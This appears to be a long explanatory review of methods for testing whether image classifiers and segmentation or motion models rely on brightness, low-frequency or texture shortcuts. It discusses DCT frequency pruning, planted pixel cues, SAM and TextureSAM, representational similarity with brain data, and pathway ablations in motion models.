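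The shape of the curve helps distinguish weak sensitivity to luminance from trouble with answering. A network with weak sensitivity needs a larger step but eventually gets nearly every image right. If accuracy levels off at 80% however large the step is, ℓ is 0.4, and the tester should look for a problem with the instructions, the answer format or the readout.

Verbal answers also need a correction for bias. Suppose a model answers "right" for 95% of right-leaning borders and 65% of left-leaning ones. Its accuracy is 65%, the average of 95% and 35%. The z-scores of the two "right" rates are 1.645 and 0.385. Half the difference between them is 0.63, and Φ(0.63) is 0.74. An unbiased model with the same sensitivity would score about 74%, assuming the evidence is normally distributed with equal variance for both directions.

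Trained outputs and verbal answers give the accuracy for these curves directly. A probe does too, but the tester should train it once on strong cues and keep it fixed, because retraining it at every strength would measure how much a probe can learn. Feature distance must first be turned into accuracy, since even a tiny change usually gives a distance above zero. To do this, the tester can present two images with fresh noise, only one of which has a border, and choose the one whose features are farther from the average for borderless images. This measures whether the features reveal a border, not which way it leans.

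A rough sweep shows where accuracy starts to rise, and most of the images should then go near the threshold. Cai and colleagues used a range from half to twice the threshold, which is a reasonable choice. In an ordinary 8-bit file, the possible pixel values are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so a uniform step can't be smaller than that.

To see how the cues combine, the tester fills a grid with every pairing of luminance and texture differences, with both cues indicating the same answer. Luminance goes on the horizontal axis and texture on the vertical axis, and a line joins the points where accuracy is 75%. The line is vertical for a network that uses only luminance and horizontal for one that uses only texture. If the network adds the two signals, the line slopes from the threshold on one axis to the threshold on the other. In the example, its equation is 30 × luminance difference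 + 1.5 × texture difference = 0.674, so half the luminance threshold combined with half the texture threshold gives 75% accuracy.

In a second grid, the cues point in opposite directions, and the grid shows the share of answers that follow texture. If this network subtracts one signal from the other, they balance where 30 × luminance difference = 1.5 × texture difference. The strongest texture difference would then balance a luminance step of 0.05, and with any larger step, more than half of the answers would follow luminance.

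## Finding low-frequency shortcuts in models trained on real data

A company with a fabric classifier already in use has real photographs rather than matched bars and dots, but it can still remove the coarsest variation from those photographs and measure the change in accuracy. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did this with images of fabrics, tissue samples, ground surfaces and several other subjects. In most of the textured collections, networks trained without the coarse variation were more accurate, which suggests that the original networks had relied on a poor cue. It is less clear that the cue was brightness, because the study also removed coarse variation in colour.

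### Removing frequencies with the cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes an image as a sum of cosine waves. Each wave has a coefficient, which measures how much of that wave the image contains. For an image of N by N pixels, the coefficients are

C(u, v) = a(u) · a(v) · Σ I(x, y) · cos[π(2x + 1)u / 2N] · cos[π(2y + 1)v / 2N]

The sum runs over all pixels. Here u and v are the numbers of half-waves across the width and height, and the scaling factor is √(1/N) for zero half-waves and √(2/N) otherwise.

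When u and v are both 0, the cosines equal 1 everywhere, so C(0, 0) is the sum of the pixel values divided by N, or N times their mean. Setting this coefficient to zero subtracts the mean from every pixel, so it has the same effect on a pixel-averaging classifier as matching the means. Patch shuffling and bilateral filtering leave the mean almost unchanged, so this test can detect a cue that they miss.

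The coefficients form a square grid with C(0, 0) in the top left corner. Şirin and colleagues removed them one diagonal at a time, starting from that corner. Each diagonal contains all the coefficients C(u, v) with the same u + v. The first holds only the mean. The second holds C(1, 0) and C(0, 1), which describe a gradual change from light on one side of the image to dark on the other. The first k diagonals contain k(k + 1)/2 coefficients. On the fabric photographs, ResNet-50 did best with 17 diagonals removed, or 153 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel.

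Removing low frequencies doesn't remove every luminance cue. If a sharp brightness step runs down the middle of an image, the single wave C(1, 0) holds about 81% of the step's energy, excluding the mean. Removing the first 17 diagonals leaves about 2.5% of that energy, concentrated near the step, and a network could still detect it.

### Retraining or pruning only the test images

Şirin and colleagues used this removal, which they call pruning, in two experiments. In one, they took a trained network, removed a single diagonal from the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy as that diagonal's contribution. In the other, they removed the same diagonals from both the training and test images and trained a network from scratch each time.

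Pruning only the test images tests the network the company already has, but part of the drop in performance may come from the images being unfamiliar. Setting C(0, 0) to zero makes the pixels average zero, so the image is far darker than an ordinary photograph. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar problem when researchers blank out an object, since the shape and colour of the blank area can influence the network's answer. A tester can reduce the problem by setting C(0, 0) to its average over the training set, which gives every image the same ordinary brightness.

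Retraining avoids the unfamiliar images but produces a different network. If the new network is as accurate as the original, the remaining frequencies are enough for the task, but the original network may not have used them. Şirin and colleagues therefore identify a low-frequency shortcut only when both the lowest diagonals contribute most to the original network's accuracy and retraining without them raises accuracy.

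### Results on images from the same collection

The team trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the much smaller MobileNet-V3, and two vision transformers, ViT-Small and ViT-Tiny. The table shows the effect of retraining on pruned images, measured on held-out images from the same collection. Results are for ResNet-50 unless other models are listed.

| Collection | Images | Classes | Change in accuracy after pruning |
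|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER Colorectal (tissue under a microscope) | 77,000 | 14 | Rose from 84% to 88% |
| GTOS (ground surfaces) | 30,000 | 40 | Rose from 69% to 77% |
| TextileNet (people wearing different fabrics) | 350,000 | 27 | Rose for both convolutional networks, but not for the transformers |
| TinyGenImages (real or AI-generated) | 35,000 | 2 | Rose |
| GalaxyMNIST (galaxies) | 10,000 | 4 | Fell by about 1% |
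| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 27,000 | 10 | Fell by about 1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 60,000 | 10 | Rose by 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3% |

The largest gain was 10%. Across the tissue, ground and fabric images, accuracy rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and collection.

Removing only the mean of each colour channel gave ResNet-50 about nine tenths of its accuracy gain on the ground images. Averaged over six training settings with one optimiser, its accuracy was 69.0% on the original images, 76.0% without the mean, and at best 76.8%, with four diagonals removed. Removing the mean also helped in all 12 settings that the team tried across two optimisers. ViT-Small behaved similarly on the tissue images, where its average accuracy rose from 78.5% to 82.1% without the mean and to at most 82.7% with more pruning.

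ViT-Small's results on the ground images were much less orderly. In one setting, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 34.7% with three diagonals removed, then reached 62.5% with seven. Şirin and colleagues report that pruning helped in every setting, but here that depends on choosing the best pruning level after seeing the results.

Subtracting the mean removes information, but there are two possible reasons why it improves accuracy on images from the same collection. The team's explanation is that once a model has learned simple features, too little error remains for it to learn finer ones. The mean may also have been noise. If photographs of the same gravel vary in exposure, subtracting the mean removes variation unrelated to the label and makes the task easier to learn. The mean-pixel baseline from the audit would help decide between these explanations. If it predicts the label well in the training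 photographs but worse in new ones, brightness or colour is a plausible shortcut. If it is near chance on both, the noise explanation is more likely.

A network can also rely heavily on an image's average colour without this harming its accuracy. In the satellite images, ResNet-50 relied on the lowest-frequency diagonal more than on any other, but retraining it without low frequencies slightly reduced its accuracy, presumably because average colour is real evidence about vegetation.

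Smaller images made the dependence stronger. Reducing the ground images from 224 to 112 and then 56 pixels across raised the contribution of the lowest diagonal from 28% to 41% and then 47%. Training on thumbnails may therefore make a brightness shortcut more likely.

### Fog and unfamiliar backgrounds

Şirin and colleagues tested the networks on images unlike those in training by adding artificial fog, Gaussian blur or a slight warping. Fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of networks trained on unpruned textured images by as much as 70%, and pruning recovered up to 40%. Blur had little effect on these networks, as we would expect if they made little use of fine detail. After pruning, its effect was mixed, because the networks depended more on the frequencies that blur weakens.

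The fog result does not prove that the networks used brightness to identify the class. A network that used only the weave might also fail when an image is much paler than anything in its training set, and pruning would still help because it removes much of the fog. The types of error would be more informative, because if the fabric classifier uses paleness as evidence of linen, fog should make it label denim as linen much more often than linen as denim.

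NICO++ is a more natural test, with photographs of 60 kinds of object, such as rabbits and flowers, in six settings: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. In each of the two main experiments, the team trained ResNet-50 on four settings and tested it on one of the others. Pruning raised accuracy by 8% in one experiment and 4% in the other, and accuracy also improved in seven other combinations. The classes are objects, so the problem isn't confined to textures. But the settings differ in colour and background layout as well as brightness, and any of these could have misled the network.

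### Pretrained models

Şirin and colleagues also tested five foundation models, which are large networks that other researchers had pretrained for general use or for tissue images. They trained a linear probe on each network's frozen features.

| Model | Parameters | Images | Contribution of the lowest diagonals | Accuracy as pruning increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86 million | Ground | 6% and 5% | Rose by up to 1.5% |
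| DINOv3 | 840 million | Ground | 3% and 2.6% | Steady, then fell |
| CLIP | 151 million | Ground | 14%, 8%, 15% and 11% | Fell sharply |
| Hibou-L | 300 million | Tissue | 6% to 9% | Steady, then fell |
| CONCH | 307 million | Tissue | High | Fell sharply |

Only DINOv2 meets both of Şirin and colleagues' conditions for a shortcut. They conclude that CLIP and CONCH are also heavily biased towards low frequencies, but the two models' performance on pruned images may have dropped for another reason. Only the probe was newly trained, so the frozen networks had to process images that looked very different from their training data. That may have made their features worse even if the original low frequencies were not misleading.

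The team attributes DINOv3's steadier results to its size, but DINOv3 may differ from DINOv2 in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. On the tissue images, a small ResNet-50 trained on pruned images reached 88%, compared with 82% for CONCH and 90% for Hibou-L. Checking for low-frequency cues is therefore still necessary when a model has been pretrained on a specialised subject.

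### Separating brightness from colour and shading

Şirin and colleagues describe the low frequencies as background features such as shading and camera effects. Their main experiments can't confirm this, because pruning the red, green and blue channels identically removed average colour along with average brightness.

To remove these cues separately, the tester can first convert the images to YCrCb, which has one brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (Cr and Cb). Y is a weighted sum of stored pixel values, so it only approximates luminance. With the usual weights, a reddish cloth with channel means of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 has a mean Y of about 0.39, and a greenish cloth with means of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 has a mean Y of about 0.48. Setting the mean of Y to zero for both cloths removes the difference in Y but keeps the reddish and greenish colours. Setting the means of Cr and Cb to zero instead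 leaves two greys of about 0.39 and 0.48.

The tester would then train a new network for each row of this table and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on the original images.

| Coefficients removed | Cue removed | Low-frequency cues left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y | Average brightness | Average colour, shading, layout of colours |
| Means of Cr and Cb | Average colour | Average brightness, shading, layout of colours |
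| Means of all three | Average brightness and colour | Shading, layout of colours |
| Low frequencies of Y except the mean | Shading and layout of light and dark areas | Average brightness and colour, layout of colours |
| Low frequencies of Cr and Cb except the means | Layout of colours | Average brightness and colour, shading |

If removing the mean of Y gives the same gain as removing all three means, average brightness was the problem. If removing either average brightness or average colour alone gives little gain, but removing both gives much more, the network can probably substitute one for the other.

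Şirin and colleagues ran part of this control on the tissue and ground images. Pruning the low frequencies of Y alone, or of Cr and Cb alone, gave lower accuracy than pruning those of all three channels, so neither brightness nor colour explains the whole effect. But each version removed the mean together with the coarser waves, so the experiment doesn't separate average brightness from shading.

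None of these conditions separates the fabric from its background. TextileNet's photographs show people wearing the clothes, so a low-frequency cue could come from the studio wall or the outline of a body. To separate them, the tester would have to mark the cloth in each photograph and change its brightness without changing the rest. A fabric company with close-up pictures of flat cloth could skip this step.

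High frequencies can also serve as shortcuts. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) trained networks on synthetic images in which particular frequency bands predicted the class. What the networks learned first depended on which frequencies, low or high, were most distinctive. A model that passes a test for low-frequency shortcuts may therefore still rely on high-frequency cues such as camera noise.

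### Planted cues

In all these experiments, the tester has to infer what the network used. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by adding a known cue to real images. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and gave each of the ten classes a different marker. In one version, the marker was a single pixel whose position and colour depended on the class. In another, it was black and white speckle, and the amount depended on the class.

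They then tested VGG-16 and ResNet-101 in three conditions. With the correct marker, both networks were almost perfect. With the marker of another class, accuracy fell to chance or below, because the networks usually named the class the marker indicated. With no marker, VGG-16's accuracy was near chance, and ResNet-101's was somewhat higher when the training marker was a single pixel. VGG-16 had thus learned to rely almost entirely on one of the photograph's 50,176 pixels.

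A third version was close to a planted brightness cue. It used grayscale photographs with added noise. The average of the noise depended on the class and lay between −50 and 50 grey levels, and the noise varied by only 4 levels either side of that average. The networks were again almost perfect when the noise matched the image's class. But they did worse with no noise than with noise from the wrong class, so they seemed to rely on the noise's pixel-to-pixel variation as well as the shift in brightness.

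Training on clean images first didn't stop the network from relying on the pixel. VGG-16 was trained on the unmarked photographs until it reached almost 90% accuracy, and then trained on photographs with the pixel. Afterwards, it scored 0% when the pixel indicated the wrong class and close to chance when there was no pixel. The pixel still reduced accuracy when only 90% of the training images had it. Accuracy on unmarked images was then about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained without the pixel.

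Malhotra and colleagues reduced this reliance by replacing VGG-16's first layer with fixed Gabor filters. The network then did about as well with the wrong pixel or speckle as with the right one, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 95% to 70%. The noise with the brightness shift still impaired its performance somewhat, possibly because some Gabor filters have weights that don't quite sum to zero.

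People are much less likely to pick up such cues. In *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), participants learning new categories relied on shape and overlooked many other features, even ones that predicted the category better. A training set may therefore contain a shortcut even if people don't notice one.

Planting a known cue tests whether the detection method works. The company could take photographs with matched means, add 0.05 to every pixel of the linen images and train a network on them. It would then test the network with the shift on linen, on denim and on neither. If accuracy depends on the shift, the network has learned the cue, and removing the mean of Y should reveal it. Repeating this with smaller shifts, or with the shift in only some of the linen images, would show the weakest cue the method can detect. If the method misses shifts smaller than 0.03, a negative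 result on the real photographs does not rule out that the network relies on a difference of 0.01.

The company should also plant brightness shifts that are random with respect to the fabric. These make brightness vary without making it predictive, so they add no shortcut. If retraining without the mean still raises accuracy, a gain like the one on the ground images is not enough to diagnose a shortcut. Both experiments test whether the method would find a brightness cue, not whether the original photographs contain one.

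Another early method reversed the brightness of each photograph, as in a film negative. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images could differ greatly on negatives. In the fabric example, a linen row of 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 becomes 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3. Its mean falls from 0.6 to 0.4, below the averaging classifier's threshold of 0.5, so the classifier would label it denim. But a negative also turns light threads into dark ones and changes every colour, so an error wouldn't prove that the change in mean caused it.

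### Segmentation models

A segmentation model divides an image into regions instead of naming its class, so a brightness shortcut would affect where it draws borders. The best-known segmentation model is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which can outline objects it was never specifically trained to find. Researchers usually score an outline by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together.

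In *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024) asked whether SAM and two related models do worse when an object's texture resembles that of its surroundings. They passed each image through the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, which computes features from windows of 7 by 7 pixels. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the object's features from those just outside its outline. They call the regression's accuracy on held-out features the object's "textural separability".

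The team first varied separability using 484 objects that each filled 5 to 25% of a photograph. SAM's IoU fell as style transfer, applied at eight strengths, made the objects and their backgrounds more alike. In three collections of real images, separability and IoU had an average rank correlation of 0.65 (Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when the two orderings match perfectly). The correlation ranged from 0.82 for a collection of cluttered videos to 0.32 for camera footage of deer, often in poor light. These figures are probably higher than they would be for individual objects, because the team correlated averages for groups of objects with similar IoU and separability.

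The team did not separate low texture contrast from low brightness contrast in this study. Style transfer can change colour and brightness along with texture, and the team reports no separate measure of colour or brightness. The separability score may even respond mainly to these two properties. If the team applied no rectifier after the convolutional layer, that layer and the logistic regression together form a single linear filter, which would barely distinguish two textures with equal means.

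In *TextureSAM*, Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2025) tried to make SAM-2, a later version of SAM, better at finding texture borders. They replaced the surfaces of objects in a large set of labelled scenes with textures from another collection, then continued training SAM-2 on the altered images. They trained one version with mild replacements and another with replacements up to full strength. They tested both on 256 natural photographs with marked texture borders and on synthetic images made only of textures.

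TextureSAM produced no regions for most images under SAM-2's default settings, so the team used a denser grid of starting points and a much lower threshold for accepting regions. They also tested SAM-2 with these settings. The table gives the mean IoU for single predicted regions and for regions formed by merging all predictions that overlapped the same true region.

| Model | Natural, single | Natural, merged | Synthetic, single | Synthetic, merged |
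|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-2, default settings | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| SAM-2, TextureSAM's settings | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| TextureSAM, mild replacement | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| TextureSAM, strong replacement | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

TextureSAM clearly outperformed SAM-2 on single regions. When both models used the same settings and their fragments were merged, that advantage disappeared on the natural photographs, and SAM-2 did better on the synthetic images. TextureSAM therefore differed mainly in keeping a texture in one piece where SAM-2 broke it up. The merged scores don't prove that SAM-2 found the texture borders, because a model that cut every image into tiny squares would also score well after merging.

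Cohen and colleagues conclude that SAM-2 is biased towards shape, while Zhang and colleagues think SAM relies mainly on texture. A model that follows brightness and colour edges could produce both sets of results. It would split gravel into separate stones and miss an object as bright as its background. Cohen and colleagues do not describe equalising the brightness of their replacement textures, so TextureSAM could also have learned to separate regions by average brightness or colour.

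To check whether TextureSAM's advantage over SAM-2 comes from texture or luminance, a tester could adapt the factorial design. The tester would fill an object and its background with different textures that have the same mean in every colour channel, then measure each model's IoU with and without a small brightness difference between the two regions. If TextureSAM outperforms SAM-2 when only texture differs, its training has improved its use of texture. If it does so only when brightness differs too, the improvement may have come from luminance.

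## Whether the results show what the network computes

Suppose a network correctly reports which way a border leans in 93% of images where only the texture differs between the two sides. The images passed the audit, so the simple brightness baselines can't explain the score. It is tempting to conclude that the network computes texture, and that it recognises denim in ordinary photographs the same way. But that conclusion combines several claims:

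- The answers depend on the texture difference and not on a memory of particular images.
- The network can also detect differences between textures that it has not seen before.
- It does this by a particular procedure, such as filter-rectify-filter.
- It uses the same procedure on ordinary photographs.

The network could score 93% even if some of these claims were false.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers say which of three questions about a network they are answering. The questions, which come from the neuroscientist David Marr, are what function the system performs, what steps it uses, and which physical parts carry them out. A cash register, for example, performs addition. It might add decimal digits from the right and carry, or work in binary, and it might do either with gears or with silicon. In the border task, the function is to report the lean whenever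 the textures differ. The steps might be filtering, rectifying and filtering again, and the parts would be particular channels in particular layers.

A test with images mainly gives evidence about the function a network computes, but it can also rule out some procedures for computing it. For example, a single linear filter can't detect a contrast border, so a network that reliably finds one must be doing something nonlinear.

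### Passing by memory

An experiment on mice shows how a subject can do well on a task without using the cue it was designed to test. For *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained mice to touch the side of a screen that contained a square. The square and its background slid back and forth in opposite directions, so motion was always enough to find the square. There were three kinds of image:

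- **Cross:** the square and the background had stripes at right angles to each other.
- **Iso:** both had stripes in the same direction, but the stripes didn't line up at the edge of the square.
- **Nat:** both had natural-looking noise, and a still frame gave hardly any sign of the square.

The mice trained on four images of each kind. They reached 88% correct on Cross after 7 days and 77% on Iso after 9, but only about 71% on Nat after 13. The team then trained four mice over 26 sessions in which the stripes gradually turned into noise, and three of them learned the full Nat version.

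Those three mice had memorised which side to touch for each of the four familiar patterns, though they had seemed to be using motion. They still got 87% right when the team showed those patterns without any motion, and they averaged only 60% on seven new noise patterns. Two macaques scored above 90% on all three kinds of image in their first session, and their accuracy on Nat fell sharply when the motion stopped.

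Poor eyesight doesn't explain the difference between the species. The mice learned much faster when only the square moved, so they could see the motion. Treeshrews and mouse lemurs have about the same visual acuity, but only the lemurs, which are primates, could find the square in new noise patterns.

A linear probe or a retrained output could memorise textures if it is trained on only a few, so it needs testing on new ones. The size of any drop in accuracy matters, because generalisation can be partial. When Luongo and colleagues moved mice from four training images to ten new ones, accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points for Cross, 6.6 for Iso and 20.6 for Nat.

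The tester should also remove the intended cue and check that accuracy falls to chance, unless another cue can replace it. The macaques, for example, did just as well on Cross and Iso without motion because the stripes still revealed the square.

### Finding a border without segmenting a figure

The mice did well on new Cross images, a type neuroscientists have often used to study figure-ground segmentation, the assignment of whole regions to an object or its background. Luongo and colleagues checked whether the task requires segmentation. They simulated 25,000 simple neurons, each consisting of a linear filter, a rectifier and random noise, and trained a linear decoder to report the square's horizontal position. The decoder worked well for Cross but not for Iso or Nat.

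This surprised the team, because nothing at the centre of the square identifies it as the figure. Vertical stripes fill the square in some images and the background in others, so a filter's response to vertical stripes doesn't indicate which region the filter is in. The decoder could instead use the edges of the square, where the orientation changes.

The simulated neurons and the decoder together form a filter-rectify-filter model, which detects a second-order cue without representing an object. Luongo and colleagues conclude that success on Cross images is not evidence of a nonlinear segmentation process. Similarly, a network that reports the direction of the border between vertical and horizontal bars in the factorial design has detected a change in orientation, but it may not have grouped either side into a surface.

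The team also tested the object classifier VGG-16. A decoder reading its middle and late layers located the square most accurately in Cross images, then Iso, then Nat. Recordings from the mouse visual cortex gave the same order. A decoder using 200 of the recorded cells explained 89% of the variation in the square's position for Cross, 53% for Iso and 9% for Nat.

Luongo and colleagues conclude that a feedforward network with no explicit segmentation can explain why the mice depended on texture. The result shows that such a network can produce the same order of difficulty across the three conditions as the mice. It is weaker evidence that mice use the same procedure, because three conditions have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match the mice one time in six. The team says confirming the resemblance will require more detailed study of the mouse's neural circuits.

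"No explicit segmentation" also describes VGG-16's design, not necessarily what the network learned. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) cites convolutional networks that developed object detectors and vision transformers that developed a form of segmentation, without being trained to do either. A tester has to examine the trained network before claiming that it doesn't segment.

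### Decodable, used and computed

Information is decodable if some procedure can recover it from a network's features. The network uses the information if changing it inside the network would change the output. Explaining how the network computes the information requires identifying the operations that produce it. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Suppose a fabric network has two features. Let b be +1 for pale cloth and −1 for dark cloth, and let t be +1 for a linen weave and −1 for a denim weave. The features are 3b and t, and the network answers "linen" when its output is positive. If the output is

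output = 3b

then the answer depends only on brightness. A linear probe on the second feature would still identify every weave correctly. The weave is decodable, but the network doesn't use it.

Now suppose another network has the same features but combines them differently:

output = 0.1 × 3b + 2 × t = 0.3b + 2t

This network always follows the weave, because 2 outweighs 0.3. If brightness and weave vary independently, brightness accounts for nine tenths of the variance in the features. Feature distance would also be misleading, because two images that differ only in brightness are 6 units apart, while two that differ only in weave are 2 units apart. A cue can therefore take up most of a network's representation but have little influence on its answers.

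Something similar may happen in real networks. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies suggesting that a network's features contain both shape and texture, and that the preference for texture arises mainly in the final decision stage. Carvalho and Lampinen describe a parallel finding in people, whose visual cortex seems to represent texture more than shape even though their answers follow shape. In both cases, we can't tell from the features alone which cue will determine the answer.

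To find out how a network computes texture, the tester needs images for which the possible procedures give different results. The contrast border with pixels of 0.4 and 0.6 on the left and 0.1 and 0.9 on the right can't distinguish three simple measures of contrast, because all three are higher on the right. A better border has pixels of 0.3 and 0.7 on the left. On the right, out of every 16 pixels, three are 0.9, three are 0.1 and ten are 0.5. Both sides still have a mean of 0.5.

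| Measure | Original border, left | Original border, right | New border, left | New border, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Mean squared deviation | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Share of pixels above 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.19 |

If asked which side of the new border has more contrast, a network that averages absolute deviations would choose the left, and a network using either of the other two measures would choose the right. A border between 0.4/0.6 and 0.25/0.75 would then distinguish the other two measures, because it has no pixels above 0.8. Such tests can only rule out procedures the tester has thought of. A network might also use one procedure for these simple patterns and another for cloth.

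### Similarity to the brain

Some researchers look for evidence of how a network works by comparing its features with brain activity. A common method, representational similarity analysis, measures how far apart each pair of images is in the network's features and in the brain activity, then correlates the two sets of distances. If the images confound two cues, the correlation can be perfect even when the network uses only one cue and the brain uses only the other.

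Suppose one network represents only brightness and another represents only weave. The tester uses two pictures of pale linen and two of dark denim. Both networks represent the two linens identically and the two denims identically, and in both, every linen is equally far from every denim. The two sets of distances therefore have a correlation of 1. If the tester instead uses one picture each of pale linen, dark linen, pale denim and dark denim, the correlation drops to −0.5 with the same networks, because the new images separate brightness from weave.

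Comparing textures with phase-scrambled noise avoids part of this problem, because the mean and spectrum stay the same. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, used 225 synthetic textures in 15 families, each with matched noise. They fed the images to a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet and calculated a modulation index for each unit:

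M = (r_texture − r_noise) / (r_texture + r_noise)

Here r is the unit's response. The average index was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second. A unit with an index of 0.18 responds about 44% more strongly to texture than to noise. In macaques, the index was about 0 in visual area V1 and about 0.12 in V2.

Two controls show that most of the preference for texture came from training rather than from the architecture. The second layer's index fell to 0.05 when only that layer had random weights. When both layers had random weights, their indices were −0.02 and 0.01.

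The match with the brain was weaker for individual texture families, as those that most affected V2 were not always the ones that most affected the second layer. Laskar and colleagues then searched for the 103 second-layer units that best fitted the V2 data, which reduced the error from 0.37 for random units to 0.03. Choosing the units after seeing the data made a close fit much easier, since there were only 15 averages to match. However, the same search in the first layer left an error of 0.61, so the second layer seems to contain something the first lacks.

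This is good evidence that the second layer responds to structure beyond the spectrum. It doesn't prove that the structure is texture in the strict sense, because the units might be responding to how scrambling changes the histogram. It also doesn't show that AlexNet uses these responses to name objects. To test that, a researcher could disable the units with the highest indices and see whether accuracy on photographs falls more than after disabling the same number of other units.

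De Paolis and colleagues asked whether networks that resemble the brain more closely also group textures more like people do. They used 5,640 texture images that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "blotchy". They passed the images through 12 convolutional networks and recorded the same kind of feature statistics that style transfer uses. They then used those statistics to cluster the images into 47 groups.

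They measured agreement with the human classes as mutual information, which is how much knowing an image's group reduces uncertainty about its class. Perfect agreement would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best networks reached about 2.7 bits, roughly the same as sorting the images without error into six or seven equally large groups.

The score did not correlate significantly with Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. The correlation was −0.13 overall and −0.26 for the part based on V2. De Paolis and colleagues conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms that these networks don't capture well.

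With only 12 networks, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.13 runs from about −0.66 to 0.48, so the study can't rule out a moderate positive relationship. The networks also weren't independent cases, since five were versions of ResNet and three were versions of DenseNet. The results do show that a network with a high Brain-Score still needs a texture test.

Part of the mismatch may come from the readout. The statistics that de Paolis and colleagues used quadruple when every feature doubles, for example because the image has higher contrast. The team does not describe matching brightness or contrast between images, so the clusters may partly reflect those differences. A classifier trained on the same statistics might also recover more of the human classes than unsupervised clustering did.

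### Changing the network as well as the images

To show that a network uses a piece of information, the tester has to change the network and see whether its answers change. In two examples from studies of motion, researchers replaced or removed part of a network and then repeated a controlled image test.

In *Object segmentation from common fate*, Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024) studied networks that find a moving object in a video. The object and background differ in both motion and appearance, so success doesn't prove that a network uses motion alone. The team therefore replaced the contents of each video with 500 random dots that moved as the original object and background did. A single frame of dots contained no information about the object.

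They compared 40 existing models of optical flow, which estimate how each point moves from one frame to the next, with a motion-energy model from 1998. Such a model applies filters in space and time that each respond to a particular direction and speed. They kept every motion model fixed and trained a segmentation network of the same design on each one's output, using 901 realistic videos and no dots.

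FlowFormer++, the most accurate optical flow model on realistic videos, had an IoU of 0.908 on them but 0.092 on the dots. The best optical flow model on the dots reached 0.381. The motion-energy model scored 0.759 on realistic videos and 0.600 on the dots. When 12 people had to choose which of two shapes they had seen in moving dots, the motion-energy model was the only one that matched them.

The team then retrained parts of the motion-energy model without changing its architecture.

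| Weights of the motion-energy model | IoU on realistic videos | IoU on random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| Filters in both stages adjusted by training | 0.804 | 0.468 |
| Second stage trained from scratch | 0.794 | 0.463 |
| First-stage filters adjusted, second stage trained from scratch | 0.827 | 0.395 |
| All layers trained from scratch | 0.593 | 0.027 |

Some training improved results on realistic videos but worsened them on dots. The version trained from scratch had all the necessary parts and still failed almost completely on dots. So having the parts for a computation, as convolutional networks do for filter-rectify-filter, doesn't guarantee that a network performs it. The team trained every version on the same realistic videos, so a different training set might have produced better results.

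In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed entire pathways from a motion model. They used the Rotating Snakes illusion, a still picture of rings that appear to turn. Each ring repeats a short sequence of light and dark elements, and the order of the elements determines the direction people see. For the control images, the team rearranged each sequence, which kept the same elements and overall layout but removed the apparent motion.

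They tested ten models on short sequences of frames that imitated different viewing conditions, including small eye movements. To score a model, they compared its estimated motion P with an ideal rotation R:

ρ = Σ⟨Pᵢ, Rᵢ⟩ / (‖P‖ · ‖R‖)

The sum is over locations i in the image, and each term is the dot product of the two motions at that location. A score of 1 means motion in the expected direction everywhere, and −1 means motion in the opposite direction everywhere. If a model's output is a uniform leftward shift of the whole picture, its score is 0, because the shift agrees with the rotation on one side of the circle and opposes it on the other. The simulated eye movement therefore can't produce a high score by itself.

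Only one model, Dual, came close to the human response, and only in part. Its output tended to be the expected rotation for grey and blue–yellow pictures, but was often the opposite rotation for red–green ones. Its scores for the grey and blue–yellow control images were close to 0.

Dual has two pathways. The first-order pathway applies fixed kinds of motion filter to a greyscale version of the frames. The higher-order pathway passes the colour frames through five convolutional layers before applying motion filters. Dual then merges the two and refines the result in several rounds. When Rosario and colleagues decoded motion from the first-order pathway alone, the score for the illusion was near 0. It rose after the pathways merged, and again with each round of refinement.

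The team then retrained Dual without one pathway or the other. Each version still measured real rotation accurately, but its response to the illusion was much less like people's. Two other models trained on the same videos also responded less like people, so the training videos alone don't explain Dual's result. But the response largely disappeared when the team left out both the videos of objects without texture and those of objects with shiny or transparent surfaces.

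These experiments make it much more likely that both pathways contribute to the illusion. The removals didn't affect how the model measured real rotation, so they didn't simply damage its ability to measure motion. But retraining produces a new network, as in the frequency-pruning experiments. The results therefore show that Dual needs both pathways to learn the illusory response, but they don't establish exactly what each pathway does in the original network.

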